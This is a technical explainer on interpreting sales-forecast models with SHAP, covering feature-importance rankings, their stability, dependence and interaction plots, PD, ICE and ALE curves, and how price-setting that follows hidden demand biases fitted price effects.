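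How a model divides the credit among correlated features depends partly on the algorithm. In gradient boosting, the feature used for the first split picks up most of the signal it shares with its near-copies, and later trees only correct what remains. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) derives the size of this advantage for an idealised booster. The first feature's score is 1/(1 − ρ²) times its twin's, where ρ is the correlation between them, so a correlation of 0.9 gives a factor of about 5. The derivation assumes that importance is proportional to the number of splits, and the researchers had to lower the factor to match real models. In a random forest, which grows its trees independently and averages them, the two scores move closer together as the number of trees increases.

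The SHAP package can show which features in the bar chart are redundant. Two features are redundant if a model could use either one and predict the outcome equally well. To measure this, the package's clustering function trains small XGBoost models on the features and compares their predictions of the outcome. It gives each pair of features a distance from 0 (fully redundant) to 1 (independent), and the bar chart draws brackets around features that are less than 0.5 apart. In SHAP's example US census data, only relationship and marital status get a bracket. Because the method measures redundancy for predicting the outcome, its results can differ from the correlation between the features. The chart still shows a separate bar for each feature, so a reader has to notice that two middling bars may represent one important thing.

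An analyst can merge them by adding up the SHAP values within each row, signs included, before taking absolute values and averaging. For the two price columns, this restores the score of 15 in both models. The order of these steps matters when the values have different signs. If last week's sales contribute +8 to a forecast and the four-week average contributes −5, together they raise it by 3 units, but adding their absolute values would give 13.

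Grouping makes sense when several columns encode the same thing, such as the lags and averages of past sales, or the weekday, the weekend flag and other calendar columns. It is less useful for variables that a manager sets separately, such as the regular price and the promotion. It is best to choose the groups before looking at the ranking, because merging enough small bars can move almost any topic up the list.

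### Moving the forecast and improving it

Unlike other common importance measures, mean absolute SHAP is calculated without actual sales, so it does not measure whether a feature moves the forecast closer to them.

Permutation importance shuffles one column, so that each row gets another row's value, and records how much the accuracy falls. scikit-learn's *Permutation feature importance* gives the formula as

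iⱼ = s − (s₁ⱼ + s₂ⱼ + … + s_Kⱼ) / K,

where s is the model's accuracy score on the intact data and s₁ⱼ to s_Kⱼ are its scores after K separate shuffles of feature j.

Tree gain adds up the reductions in training error from all the splits on a feature. SAGE (Shapley additive global importance) uses the Shapley formula, but it divides the model's accuracy, rather than a forecast, among the features.

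| Measure | What it measures | Uses actual sales? |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute SHAP | Average movement of the forecast | No |
| Permutation importance | Accuracy lost when the column is shuffled | Yes, preferably from new weeks |
| Tree gain | Error removed by the feature's splits | Yes, from the training weeks |
| SAGE | The feature's share of the model's accuracy | Yes, preferably from new weeks |

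The difference shows up when a model has overfitted, meaning that it has learned chance patterns in its training data. The example model might also have learned to add 20 units when the week's first invoice number is odd and subtract 20 when it is even, although the number has nothing to do with sales. Its mean absolute SHAP value would be 20, enough to rank it second, ahead of price. On new weeks, its permutation importance would be zero on average, because shuffled invoice numbers predict sales no worse than the real ones. Its SAGE score would be negative, because the forecasts would be better without it. Its tree gain would still be positive, because splitting on it reduced the error in the training weeks.

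*Feature Importance*, a chapter adapted from Christoph Molnar's textbook on interpretable machine learning, shows how far overfitting can go. A model trained on 200 rows of 50 random features to predict a random target had an average error of 0.29 on its training data and 0.82 on new data. According to scikit-learn, features that matter on the training data but not on new data are a warning sign. Calculating SHAP values on new weeks does not give the same warning. mlr3book's *Model Interpretation* notes that measures based on predictions alone differ less between training and test data. The odd-or-even column, for example, would score 20 on both the training weeks and the new weeks.

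Permutation importance is also hard to interpret when features are correlated. In *Pitfalls to Avoid when Interpreting Machine Learning Models*, Molnar, König and colleagues (2020) trained a random forest to predict bike rentals from temperature, apparent temperature and humidity. The two temperatures had a correlation of 0.992. Ordinary shuffling, which produces impossible days such as a hot day that feels freezing, gave importances of 729 for temperature, 689 for apparent temperature and 578 for humidity. Conditional shuffling, which keeps each feature's values consistent with the others, gave 285, 266 and 597, moving humidity from last place to first. Both results are correct, but the conditional version measures only what a feature adds to the others, and each temperature adds little to the other.

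In *Null importance*, Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) found similar disagreements when they applied many such measures to ten kinds of simulated data. When two features were near-copies, refitting the model without one of them hardly reduced accuracy, so both looked unimportant by that test, but both scored high on permutation importance. The three researchers argue that measures of different things should not be treated as competing. For a sales model, running both SHAP and permutation importance is useful and takes little compute. A feature that ranks high on SHAP but has near-zero permutation importance is worth checking for overfitting.

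A very low SHAP score also does not prove that the model ignores a feature, although analysts often drop the features at the bottom of the ranking. In *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) constructed a model that depends on a feature whose SHAP value is zero in every row. Interventional SHAP combines feature values from different rows, which can create unrealistic rows. In their model, the forecasts for these unrealistic rows exactly cancel the feature's effect on the forecasts for real rows. They used an optimiser to find this model, so the example proves that the problem can occur, but not that it is common. They recommend shuffling every column separately before computing the SHAP values, and they proved that a feature with a small score on the shuffled data has little influence on the forecasts.

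### How stable the ranking is

Training usually involves random choices, such as which rows each tree uses, and a random seed determines these choices. A new seed can produce an equally accurate model with a different ranking. When two features are interchangeable, for example, each is equally likely to rank first. Caraker and colleagues compared rankings across seeds for 77 public datasets and found them unstable in 68% of the datasets. They also proved that when features are correlated, no ranking can be at once faithful to a single model, stable under retraining and free of ties.

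One proposed way to make the ranking more reliable is to train about 25 models with different seeds, average each feature's scores, and report a tie when the difference between two features is too small. The test divides the average difference by its standard error. Suppose promotion scores 1 unit higher than price on average, and the difference has a standard deviation of 5 across the 25 models. The standard error is 5/√25 = 1, so the ratio is also 1. This is below the usual threshold of 1.96, so the two features are reported as tied.

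Other recent measurements vary widely. Researchers usually report the Spearman correlation between two rankings, which is 1 for the same order, around 0 for unrelated orders and −1 for opposite ones. For data from elite leagues, *Interpretable Machine Learning for Football Performance Analysis* reports an average correlation of 0.990 across seeds for a random forest and 0.909 for a neural network.

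A correlation over all features can mislead, though, as Balfaqih and Arief (2026) found in *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification*. They trained six kinds of model to predict whether a shipment would go by air or surface transport, repeated the training on 20 random splits of the data, and compared all 190 pairs of rankings for each kind. Over all 47 features, the linear model was the most stable, with a correlation of 0.917, while the tree models averaged only 0.76 to 0.79 because dozens of features with importance near zero kept changing places. For the top five features, the order reversed. The overlap, which is the number of features in both top fives divided by the number in either, was 0.80 for gradient boosting and 0.76 for the random forest, but 0.38 for the least stable neural network.

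SHAP rankings from different kinds of model overlapped less. The average overlap between their top fives was 0.44, even though the models' accuracies were within four percentage points of each other. SHAP had still identified features that mattered to each model, since neutralising a model's five top-ranked features changed its predictions about four times as much as neutralising five random ones. The models used different features to reach similar accuracy, so one model's ranking is only one of several good descriptions of how to predict the outcome.

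Approximate methods such as Kernel SHAP add noise to the SHAP values. For single forecasts of a neural network on a consumer-credit dataset, *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) reports that two runs ranked different features first in 43% of comparisons. On two other datasets, the most common top feature ranked first in 96 to 97% of cases. Averaging over many rows removes much of this noise, and TreeSHAP avoids it as long as the background data stay the same.

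Importance rankings are harder to reproduce across years, because conditions change as well as the model. *Measurable Does Not Imply Transportable* (2026) compares rankings across years of agricultural field trials. For 2024, the correlation between rankings was 0.39 for the main effects and −0.70 for the interactions between plant variety and environment. The top five lists for the interactions had no feature in common. Those rankings came from regression coefficients as well as SHAP, so the figures do not apply directly to sales models. But a retailer has good reason to expect rankings to shift from year to year. A price war alone would increase the variation in prices and move price up the ranking, even if customers responded to each euro of price change as before.

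### What ranked highest in Walmart's sales data

Nowak and Kościelniak (2026), in *Explainable Machine Learning and Necessary Condition Analysis for Product Sales Forecasting*, ranked the features of a model for data from the M5 competition. They used 33,681 daily rows from July 2015 to May 2016, covering 109 product-store combinations. The 42 features included past sales, prices, the calendar, special events, and product and store identity.

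They compared five trained models with a naive rule that repeats the sales of the same weekday a week earlier. In the first round, they trained on earlier days, tested on the following 28 days and repeated this from several starting points. The final test covered the last 28 days of the data:

| Model | Root mean squared error (units) | Absolute errors as a share of sales |
|---|---|---|
| Extra Trees | 1.62 | 77% |
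| Random forest | 1.66 | 80% |
| LightGBM | 1.68 | 80% |
| Ridge regression | 1.69 | 78% |
| XGBoost | 1.69 | 79% |
| Naive rule | 2.30 | 98% |

Extra Trees, which averages many trees with partly random cut-offs, performed best in both rounds. It explained 59% of the variation in daily sales. Ridge regression, a linear model, came close. The error was 77%, but these products sold only about 1.2 units a day on average, and such small numbers are hard to predict. The predictions were worst on the busiest days. Because the features include the previous day's sales, the test seems to consist of one-day-ahead forecasts, which are easier than forecasts made four weeks in advance.

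Nowak and Kościelniak then ranked the winning model's features by SHAP score, measured in units per day, and by permutation score, measured as the increase in root mean squared error.

| Feature | SHAP rank | SHAP score | Permutation rank | Permutation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average sales, last 56 days | 1 | 0.353 | 1 | 0.167 |
| Average sales, last 28 days | 2 | 0.319 | 4 | 0.132 |
| Product identity | 3 | 0.183 | 3 | 0.136 |
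| Average sales, last 14 days | 4 | 0.164 | 8 | 0.015 |
| Weekend | 5 | 0.127 | 2 | 0.166 |
| Volatility of sales, last 56 days | 6 | 0.067 | Not in top 10 | – |
| Day linked to SNAP, the US food-aid programme | 11 | – | 5 | 0.027 |

Nowak and Kościelniak stress that the two lists agree, and the leading features are much the same, but the lists differ in places. The weekend flag moves the forecast about a third as far as the 56-day average does, yet shuffling either one reduces the model's accuracy by the same amount. The 14-day average moves the forecast more than the weekend flag does, but shuffling it barely reduces accuracy, probably because the other averages carry similar information.

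These results come from one model with one fixed seed, so they are reproducible, but they don't show how much the order would change with another seed. The order also depends on which columns the model uses. Kuti-Kreszács also used M5 data, with past weeks' sales but no rolling averages, and the latest week's sales ranked first. In Nowak and Kościelniak's ranking, which included rolling averages, yesterday's sales ranked fifteenth.

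The high ranking of rolling averages means the model mostly predicts that products will keep selling at their recent rate. Managers can use this when ordering stock and when judging whether to distrust a forecast, for example after a product launch or a long stockout. Rolling averages also score high partly because the data includes both fast and slow sellers. A 56-day average separates the two, so it moves forecasts far from the overall baseline even if each product's sales are steady from week to week.

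The averages do not explain why a product sold well, and nobody can change the last 56 days of sales. Their rank also does not show that price and promotions are weak, because past sales already reflect past prices and promotions. The current price is missing from the top 20 of both lists. Customers may have ignored it, prices may have moved too little to matter, or the importance of price may be split among the five price columns and the product's identity. Advertising and local promotions have no bars because the dataset does not record them.

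## How a dependence plot is drawn and what its shape means

An importance ranking gives each feature one number, so it cannot show whether the forecast falls steadily as the price rises or drops sharply at a particular price. A dependence plot shows this for a single feature. For most sales models, differences in height on the plot only approximate the effect of changing that feature in the model's input, and the approximation is sometimes bad.

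### One dot per row

Each dot stands for one row of the table, with the feature's value on the horizontal axis and its SHAP value on the vertical axis. In the three-feature model of price, promotion and holiday, the dots for price lie on a straight line from 30 at €3 to −30 at €5. The line falls by 30 units per euro, as the forecast does.

The height of a dot is not a forecast. A dot at €3 has a height of 30 both in an ordinary week with a forecast of 110 units and in a promoted holiday week with a forecast of 210. *Using 23 Years of ACS/SBC Data to Understand Backgrounds* (Clark, Avila and colleagues, 2026) includes the same reminder about its plots, which explain stray light in images from a Hubble Space Telescope camera.

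The price dots cross zero at €4 only because that is the average price in the background data. A height of zero therefore does not mean that the feature has no effect, and a manager would be wrong to read €4 as the price at which customers start to object.

By default, the software adds a light grey histogram along the bottom to show how many rows lie at each value, according to SHAP's *scatter plot* documentation. The software can also cut off the most extreme values, for example the lowest and highest 1%. Cutting them makes the plot easier to read, but if a shop rarely discounts deeply, it also removes the deepest discounts from the plot.

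In the plot for promotion, the dots form two columns because promotion is either 0 or 1. The software can widen the columns by shifting each dot slightly sideways at random. The right-hand column, for weeks with a promotion, has dots at 63 for holiday weeks and 48 for other weeks. The left-hand column, for weeks without one, has dots at −21 for holiday weeks and −16 for other weeks. The dots within a column differ in height because promotion interacts with holiday, with the model adding 100 units for a promotion in a holiday week and 60 in any other week. Price has no interactions, so all its dots at €3 have the same height.

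Vertical spread among dots with the same feature value usually indicates an interaction. This rule holds for exact interventional SHAP values. Conditional SHAP values can spread even when the model has no interactions, because a feature's SHAP value then also reflects the information it carries about correlated features.

### How the software picks the colour

Colouring the dots by a second feature can show where the spread comes from. In the promotion plot, colouring by holiday makes the dots at 63 and −21 one colour and those at 48 and −16 another.

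The analyst can name the second feature or let the software choose the one that seems to interact most. The R package shapviz documents its method for choosing:

1. Sort the rows into bins by the value of the plotted feature, so that the rows in a bin have similar prices, for example.
2. Within each bin, fit a straight line that predicts the SHAP values from a candidate colour feature, and record the R², the share of their variation that the line explains.
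3. Average the R² over the bins, repeat for the other candidates, and choose the feature with the highest average.

For promotion, the two bins are the two columns of dots. Holiday explains all the variation within each column and price explains none, so the plot colours the dots by holiday.

The software's choice of interacting feature is a quick guess, not a measurement. SHAP's documentation for its version of the function notes that it only bins the SHAP values, and refers users to XGBoost for true interaction values. By default, shapviz gives equally large bins the same weight, even if the SHAP values vary widely in one and hardly at all in another. A feature can also be chosen because it is correlated with the one that really interacts. If the shop always builds up stock before holidays, opening stock could explain the spread nearly as well as the holiday flag.

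The plot may be hard to read even when the dots are coloured by the right feature. *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (2023) points out that this happens when the interactions are complex. For example, price might interact with promotion, season and store size at once, but the plot's single colour scale can show only one of them.

### Splitting a SHAP value into a main effect and interactions

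SHAP interaction values measure what the colours only suggest. Lundberg and colleagues introduced them along with the dependence plot. For two features i and j, the interaction value is

Φᵢⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 2)! / (2 (M − 1)!) ] × [ v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S that contains neither feature. The second bracket is the amount that the two features add together beyond what each adds alone. The 2 in the first bracket splits this amount equally between them. What remains of a feature's SHAP value after subtracting all its interaction values is its main effect.

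Take the promoted holiday week at €3. Without price in the set, the second bracket is 180 − 148 − 105 + 97 = 24. With price, it is 210 − 178 − 135 + 127 = 24. Each set has a weight of 1/4, so the interaction value is 12 for promotion and 12 for holiday. Promotion's SHAP value of 63 consists of this 12 and a main effect of 51. The four kinds of week give:

| Kind of week | SHAP value of promotion | Main effect | Interaction with holiday |
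|---|---|---|---|
| Promotion and holiday | 63 | 51 | 12 |
| Promotion only | 48 | 51 | −3 |
| Holiday only | −21 | −17 | −4 |
| Neither | −16 | −17 | 1 |

The main effect is the same for every promotion week, so plotting it alone removes the vertical spread. The interaction is plotted separately. shapviz's *SHAP Dependence Plot* doubles the interaction values to show the whole interaction, which would put the first row at 24 instead of 12.

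Lundberg and colleagues tried this on a model of the risk of death for 9,932 people. The dots for high blood pressure spread widely, and colouring them by age showed that high blood pressure raised the model's predicted risk more in younger people. Removing the interactions left very little spread, and the interaction with age accounted for most of the spread removed.

Interaction values can also reveal patterns that are hard to see in ordinary SHAP values. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, examined sex in a similar model. Being male always raised the predicted risk, which obscured how the gap between men and women changed with age. The interaction between sex and age showed that the gap was widest at about 60. A promotion flag that always raises the forecast could hide a seasonal pattern in the same way.

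SHAP interaction values take longer to compute than ordinary SHAP values because the tree algorithm has to repeat its work for every feature. With 40 features, the computation takes about 40 times as long, and each row then has 780 pairs of features to inspect. It makes sense to compute the interaction values for a sample of rows and look at the few largest interactions.

### Why the slope can differ from the model's response

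The obvious way to read the promotion plot is to subtract the left-hand dots from the right-hand ones. In holiday weeks, this gives 63 − (−21) = 84 units. But switching the promotion on in the model's input raises the forecast by 100. The missing 16 units are in another plot:

| When the promotion is switched on | Holiday weeks | Other weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Change in promotion's SHAP value | 84 | 64 |
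| Change in holiday's SHAP value | 16 | −4 |
| Change in price's SHAP value | 0 | 0 |
| **Change in the forecast** | **100** | **60** |

A forecast is the baseline plus all the SHAP values. A promotion changes two of those values, but the dependence plot for promotion shows only one. Separating out the main effect does not give the change in the forecast for a given week either. Its difference of 51 − (−17) = 68 units is a weighted average of the change in holiday weeks (100 units) and in other weeks (60 units).

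The plot in this example at least has the right direction, but Günther and colleagues show that the direction can also be wrong. They trained a boosted model of 100 small trees on a public dataset of heart patients and plotted the SHAP values of age for one patient and the 50 most similar ones. The dots rose with age, which suggests that the model would give this patient a higher risk score if they were older. But when the researchers increased the patient's age in the input and changed nothing else, the score fell.

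Their explanation is that the SHAP values of other features changed too. Among the patients with exercise-induced chest pain, for instance, the SHAP value of that symptom ranged from 0.3 to 0.5, so it depended on something besides the symptom, possibly age. Similarly, in a sales model, the dots for discount may rise from left to right across a set of similar weeks, even though a deeper discount in one of those weeks would lower that week's forecast.

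The slope is sure to match the model's response everywhere only if the model is additive, which means that it is a sum of functions of one feature each:

f(x) = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_M(x_M).

If the model is a sum of single-feature functions fⱼ(xⱼ), the interventional SHAP value of feature j is fⱼ(xⱼ) minus its average. Changing one feature leaves the other features' SHAP values unchanged, so the whole change in the forecast appears in that feature's own plot.

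A single feature, such as price in the example, can meet this condition even if the rest of the model does not. Mayer (2022) proved in *SHAP for additively modeled features in a boosted trees model* that the dots for such a feature follow the model's response exactly, apart from a vertical shift. XGBoost and LightGBM let the analyst enforce the condition by barring a feature from sharing a tree with any other. Mayer did this for two of the ten features in a model of insurance claims. The dots for those two ran exactly parallel to the model's response, while the dots for the other features were scattered.

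A retailer could apply the same restriction to price, but the model could then no longer learn, for example, that customers react more strongly to price during a promotion. Comparing the test error with and without the restriction shows how much accuracy is lost overall, although the loss can be small overall and large in promotion weeks.

### Testing how close a model is to additive

Few unrestricted sales models are additive, but many may be nearly additive, at least among similar rows. Günther and colleagues test this by measuring the unexplained variance, which is how much a feature's SHAP value varies among rows with the same value of that feature, averaged over all rows. If the unexplained variance is at most ε for each of the M features, some additive model approximates the original with a mean squared error of at most M²ε.

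In the three-feature model, promotion's dots at 63 and 48 have a variance of 36, and those at −21 and −16 have a variance of 4. A quarter of weeks have a promotion, so the average variance is 0.25 × 36 + 0.75 × 4 = 12. The average is also 12 for holiday and is zero for price. The bound is therefore 3² × 12 = 108, so the typical error is at most 10.4 units, compared with an actual value of 6.9.

The error is very uneven, though it may look small next to an average forecast of 97 units. The additive approximation is 24 units too low in promoted holiday weeks, which make up 5% of the data, and at most 8 units off in all other weeks. A retailer probably most wants to understand the promoted holiday weeks, so the test is worth running on them separately.

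A low unexplained variance can also be misleading when two features always move together. For example, the earlier tree forecasts 200 units for a low price with a promotion and 100 otherwise. If the shop has always run its promotions and low prices in the same half of weeks, the interventional SHAP value of price is 25 in every low-price week and −25 in every other week. At each price the dots have no vertical spread, and the unexplained variance is zero. But the 50-unit gap between the two values does not match the effect on the forecast of changing the price alone in any week. Raising the price in a promotion week lowers the forecast by 100 units, and lowering it in any other week changes nothing. The additive approximation is exact for the weeks that occurred, but not for a week in which only one of the two features changes.

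Günther and colleagues propose supplying SHAP values with an information sheet, the Explanation Card, which includes a check for this. For each row in a group of similar rows, they vary the feature in the model's input and draw the resulting change in the forecast as a curve through that row's dot. They then mark the highest and lowest points of all the curves at each value of the feature, which gives two lines that form an envelope around the dots. The plot is a fair guide to the model's response for these rows if the envelope is narrow, but not if it is wide.

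For the tree, the envelope runs from −25 to 25 at the low price and from −75 to −25 at the high price, even though all the dots at each price are at the same height. In the three-feature model, it runs from 44 to 79 with a promotion and from −37 to −12 without one. If an envelope is wide enough to allow both a rise and a fall, the direction is uncertain. But the width depends on the most extreme row, so one unusual week can make an otherwise reliable plot look useless. Plotting the individual curves shows whether that has happened.

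### Partial dependence and related curves

Older methods plot the forecast itself, rather than SHAP values, as one feature changes. They differ in which rows they use and what they hold fixed.

An individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve belongs to one row. It holds all the other features at that row's values, changes the plotted feature step by step and records the forecast. A partial dependence curve is the average of the ICE curves:

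PD(p) = [ f(p, rest of row 1) + … + f(p, rest of row n) ] / n.

At each price p, a partial dependence plot shows the average forecast if every row had that price and kept its other features. Like interventional SHAP, it therefore includes combinations of features that never occur, for which the model has to extrapolate. Molnar and colleagues warn that the average gives these extrapolated forecasts the same weight as forecasts for realistic rows.

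Accumulated local effects (ALE) curves avoid most of this guessing. The software divides the price range into short intervals. For each row, it changes the price only from the lower to the upper edge of the interval that the row is already in, and leaves the other features alone. It averages these changes within each interval and adds them up from left to right. *Consumption Stimulus with Digital Coupons* (2025), a study of how the effect of coupons varies between people, writes the sum in a form that becomes, for a sales forecast,

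ALE(p) = Σ (1/n_b) Σ [ f(z_b, rest of row) − f(z_{b−1}, rest of row) ].

The outer sum runs over the intervals b up to price p, and the inner sum runs over the n_b rows in each interval, which has edges z_{b−1} and z_b. Most versions then shift the curve so its average is zero.

An invented example shows how far the methods can disagree. A shop runs promotions in a quarter of all weeks. Its prices are spread evenly between €2.50 and €3.50 in those weeks, and between €3.50 and €4.50 in the others. Each extra euro lowers the model's predicted sales by 50 units during a promotion and by 20 otherwise.

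| Method | Change from €2.50 to €3.50 | Change from €3.50 to €4.50 | Whole range |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICE, promotion week | −50 | −50 | −100 |
| ICE, other week | −20 | −20 | −40 |
| Partial dependence | −27.5 | −27.5 | −55 |
| ALE | −50 | −20 | −70 |
| Interventional SHAP dots | −38.75 | −23.75 | −66.25 |

(The total for the SHAP dots includes a drop of 3.75 at €3.50, where the promotion weeks end.)

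Partial dependence has the same slope everywhere, but the forecast doesn't change at that rate in any kind of week. ALE has the right slope in each half of the range, because it uses only promotion weeks on the left and only other weeks on the right, but its total of −70 doesn't apply to any single week. Molnar and colleagues therefore recommend ALE over partial dependence for correlated features, but only for reading one interval at a time. The SHAP dots lie between the two, because interventional SHAP averages over the same unrealistic rows as partial dependence and also uses each row's actual forecast.

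*Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) likewise reserves partial dependence and ICE for independent inputs. *TWICE* (2026), a study of wages, added ALE curves because partial dependence on age or years with the same employer would include young workers with impossibly long careers.

ALE curves are noisy when the intervals are short, because each interval contains few rows, but long intervals bring back unrealistic combinations of feature values. Like partial dependence, ALE averages over interactions. Molnar and colleagues simulated a feature that raised the outcome in half of the cases and lowered it by the same amount in the other half. The partial dependence curve was almost flat, and only the ICE curves showed the two opposite effects.

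When price and promotion are correlated, ALE is the best single summary of how the forecast responds to price. For a particular kind of week, the analyst can use ICE curves for those weeks, as long as each curve covers only the range of prices seen in similar weeks. The dependence plot is most useful for spotting interactions. None of these plots shows how customers would respond to a new price without further assumptions about what causes sales.

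### Thin data, steps and logarithms

The ends of a dependence plot are usually its least reliable parts. If only three of 500 weeks had a price below €2.50 and all three were clearance sales, the dots there reflect the model's forecasts for clearance sales. Clark and colleagues found that their dots often scattered more at both ends of a feature's range. They advise caution with any widely scattered trend, even if the overall slope looks clear, and shade the band that holds 90% of the SHAP values around each point.

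They take scatter as a sign that the model has not determined the relationship precisely, whereas the SHAP documentation attributes it to interactions. Both can be right, because a flexible model trained on few rows may pick up chance interactions, which spread the dots exactly as real ones do. The shaded band cannot separate chance interactions from real ones because it describes the dots of only one trained model. Retraining the model on resampled weeks can separate them, because chance interactions tend to change or disappear while stable ones come back.

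Tree models also affect the shape of the plot. Their forecasts change in steps, so the dots for price form flat stretches with jumps between them. If the shop has charged only €1.49 and €1.99, the jump could be anywhere between those prices and the model would fit the data equally well, so a cut-off at €1.75 is no evidence that customers care about €1.75. Trees also do not extrapolate, so an ICE or partial dependence curve that extends to €0.99 ends in a flat stretch, which can look as if cutting the price further would not raise sales.

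If the model forecasts the logarithm of sales, equal distances on the vertical axis represent equal percentage changes, not equal numbers of units. In Mayer's insurance model, which also uses logarithms, being female raised the log of the expected claim by 0.32, or about 38%. Suppose that in a sales model's price plot, all the dots at €3 have a value of 0.20 and all the dots at €4 have a value of −0.26. The difference of −0.46 means the forecast is 37% lower at €4. Dividing −0.46 by the change in the log of the price, 0.288, gives the elasticity of the forecast, about −1.6.

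The spread of the dots also depends on the scale used for sales. A promotion that always adds 65% has no interactions on a logarithmic scale, so its dots form two tidy rows. When sales are measured in units, the same promotion adds far more in a busy store than in a quiet one, so its dots would scatter.

### Checking a plot by changing the model's input

An analyst with access to the model can test a dependence plot directly:

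1. Choose the rows that the question is about, such as next month's holiday weeks, and a change to test, such as a price of €3.49 instead of €3.99. Check that similar rows in the training data include both prices.
2. Copy the rows and change the price in the copies. Also update every column that the retailer calculates from the price, such as the percentage discount or the gap to last week's price. Otherwise the model receives rows that contradict themselves.
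3. Decide whether the promotion flag should change too. Changing the price alone and changing it together with the flag are different tests, and the dependence plot for price corresponds at best to the first.
4. Run the model on the originals and the copies, and subtract one forecast from the other in each row. Convert log forecasts to units first if the question is about units.
5. Compare these changes with the difference in height between the dots at the two prices, using the same scale for both. Keep the results separate for promotion and other weeks, or for whichever feature explains the spread.
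6. If they disagree, compute the SHAP values of the copies with the same background data as before. The changes in all the SHAP values must add up to the change in the forecast on the scale that SHAP explains, so this shows which other features account for the difference.
7. Repeat the test with several models trained on resampled weeks.

For promotion in the three-feature model, an analyst would compare 84 with 100 in holiday weeks and 64 with 60 in other weeks in step 5, then trace both gaps to the holiday feature in step 6. With gaps of this size, the analyst can still use the plot to show that promotions raise the forecast more in holiday weeks, but should take the number of units from step 4. If the direction changes between retrained models in step 7, neither the plot nor the direct test gives a reliable answer for those rows.

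## How hidden demand distorts the apparent effects of price and promotion

Changing the price in a model's input shows how its sales prediction changes. Customers may respond quite differently to a real price change, because the model was trained on prices that people often chose by guessing how much the shop would sell anyway.

### Why prices and promotions follow demand

Supermarkets tend to cut prices when demand is high. In *Why Don't Prices Rise During Periods of Peak Demand?*, Chevalier, Kashyap and Rossi (2003) examined seven and a half years of data from a large Chicago chain. They found that prices tended to fall during a product's seasonal peak, mostly because the retailer accepted a smaller margin. During Lent, for example, the margin on tuna fell by 5%, according to Chicago Booth's *Why High Demand Doesn’t Always Mean High Price*. The pattern fits a loss-leader strategy, in which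 shops advertise a popular product at a low price to attract customers and make their money on the other items those customers buy.

Butters, Sacks and Seo (2025), in *Why Do Retail Prices Fall During Seasonal Demand Peaks?*, also found that prices fell when seasonal demand peaked, using national data on dozens of categories. Prices fell by only about 1.5% on average, while demand in the median category varied by about 20% with the season. In most categories, demand was also more sensitive to price at its peak, which could explain the lower prices without loss leaders.

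A model with calendar columns can account for the season, but not for a festival or a competitor's closure that only the manager knew about when planning the discounts. Other businesses, such as a hotel near trade fairs, charge more when they expect to be busy.

### The bias in a linear model

Hong and colleagues work out the consequences in a simple case:

log sales = β × log price + ξ + noise

log price = −δ × ξ + ν

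Here β is the true elasticity, and ξ is hidden demand, measured from its normal level. The retailer's discounting habit is δ, which is positive if the retailer discounts more when hidden demand is high. The term ν covers all other reasons for price changes, such as costs. Hidden demand, ν and the noise are independent of one another.

A linear model that minimises squared forecast error learns the slope

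Cov(log sales, log price) / Var(log price),

where Var is the variance and Cov the covariance, which measures how far two quantities move together. By the first equation, the numerator is β × Var(log price) + Cov(ξ, log price). By the second, Cov(ξ, log price) is −δ × Var(ξ). Therefore

fitted slope = β − δ × Var(ξ) / Var(log price),

with Var(log price) = δ² × Var(ξ) + Var(ν).

Suppose β = −2, δ = 0.5, Var(ξ) = 0.04 and Var(ν) = 0.01. Hidden demand then typically moves sales by about 20% in either direction, and the retailer responds to a 20% rise with a price cut of about 10%. The variance of the log price is 0.25 × 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.02, so the fitted slope is −2 − 0.5 × 0.04 / 0.02 = −3. The model forecasts 37% more sales at a price 10% lower. If the retailer made the same cut without expecting a busy week, sales would rise by only 23%.

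| True elasticity β | Retailer's habit δ | Var(ν) | Var(log price) | Fitted slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.02 | −3 |
| −2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.01 | −4 |
| −2 | 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.10 | −2.2 |
| −2 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.05 | −2.8 |
| −2 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | −2 |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.01 | 0.02 | +0.5 |

The bias is largest when prices change only in response to demand, and it shrinks as they vary more for other reasons. Strengthening the retailer's habit can also reduce the bias. Doubling δ to 1 brings the slope slightly closer to its true value because prices then vary much more.

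The formula does not include the number of rows. If the noise has a variance of 0.02, the 95% confidence interval for the slope runs from about −3.2 to −2.8 with 200 rows, and from −3.02 to −2.98 with 20,000. As in the hotel example, more data make the estimate more precise without correcting it. Hong and colleagues found the same pattern in simulated store data.

The derivation assumes that hidden demand raises sales without changing how customers respond to price. If shoppers are more price-sensitive at busy times, as Butters and colleagues found for seasonal peaks, there is a second distortion. The discounts in the data occur in the weeks when discounts work best, so the same discount in an average week would raise sales less.

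### The fitted slope in the SHAP charts

With log price as the only feature, the SHAP formula for linear models gives, in the first example,

φ = −3 × (log price − average log price).

At a price 10% below the geometric average, the SHAP value is 0.316. Customers' response to the price accounts for 0.211 of this, and the remaining 0.105 is the extra hidden demand that usually comes with such a low price. SHAP cannot separate the two because the model contains only their sum. The dependence plot for log price is a straight line with a slope of −3, the slope the model learned.

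The importance ranking changes too. A slope of −3 instead of −2 makes the bar for price 50% longer. In the table's last row, the fitted slope has the wrong sign but the right size, so the bar is as long as it would be for the true elasticity. If the true elasticity were −1 with the same habit of charging more in busy weeks, the two influences would cancel, so the fitted slope would be zero and price would have no bar, even though a 10% price cut would raise sales by 11%.

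### When higher prices seem to sell more

The last row of the table describes a retailer that raises prices when it expects high demand. The dependence plot for price slopes upwards, which suggests that a 10% price increase would raise sales by about 5%. The increase would in fact lower sales by about 5%.

The hidden factor can also be a fixed difference between stores. Gupta and Kamble (2026), in *Causal Multi-Task Demand Learning*, give an example in which every store loses one unit of sales for each extra unit of price, but some stores have more demand than others. Each manager knows the store's demand and sets the price close to the level that maximises revenue. A store that would sell 8 units at a price of zero charges 4 and sells 4, while one that would sell 12 charges 6 and sells 6. Comparing the two suggests that each extra unit of price adds a unit of sales. With the example's small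 random pricing errors, the slope across all stores is +0.6, although it is −1 within each store.

Adding a column for store identity would help here, because the model could compare sales at the same store at different times, but it would not account for hidden changes in a store's demand over time, such as a rise during a local festival.

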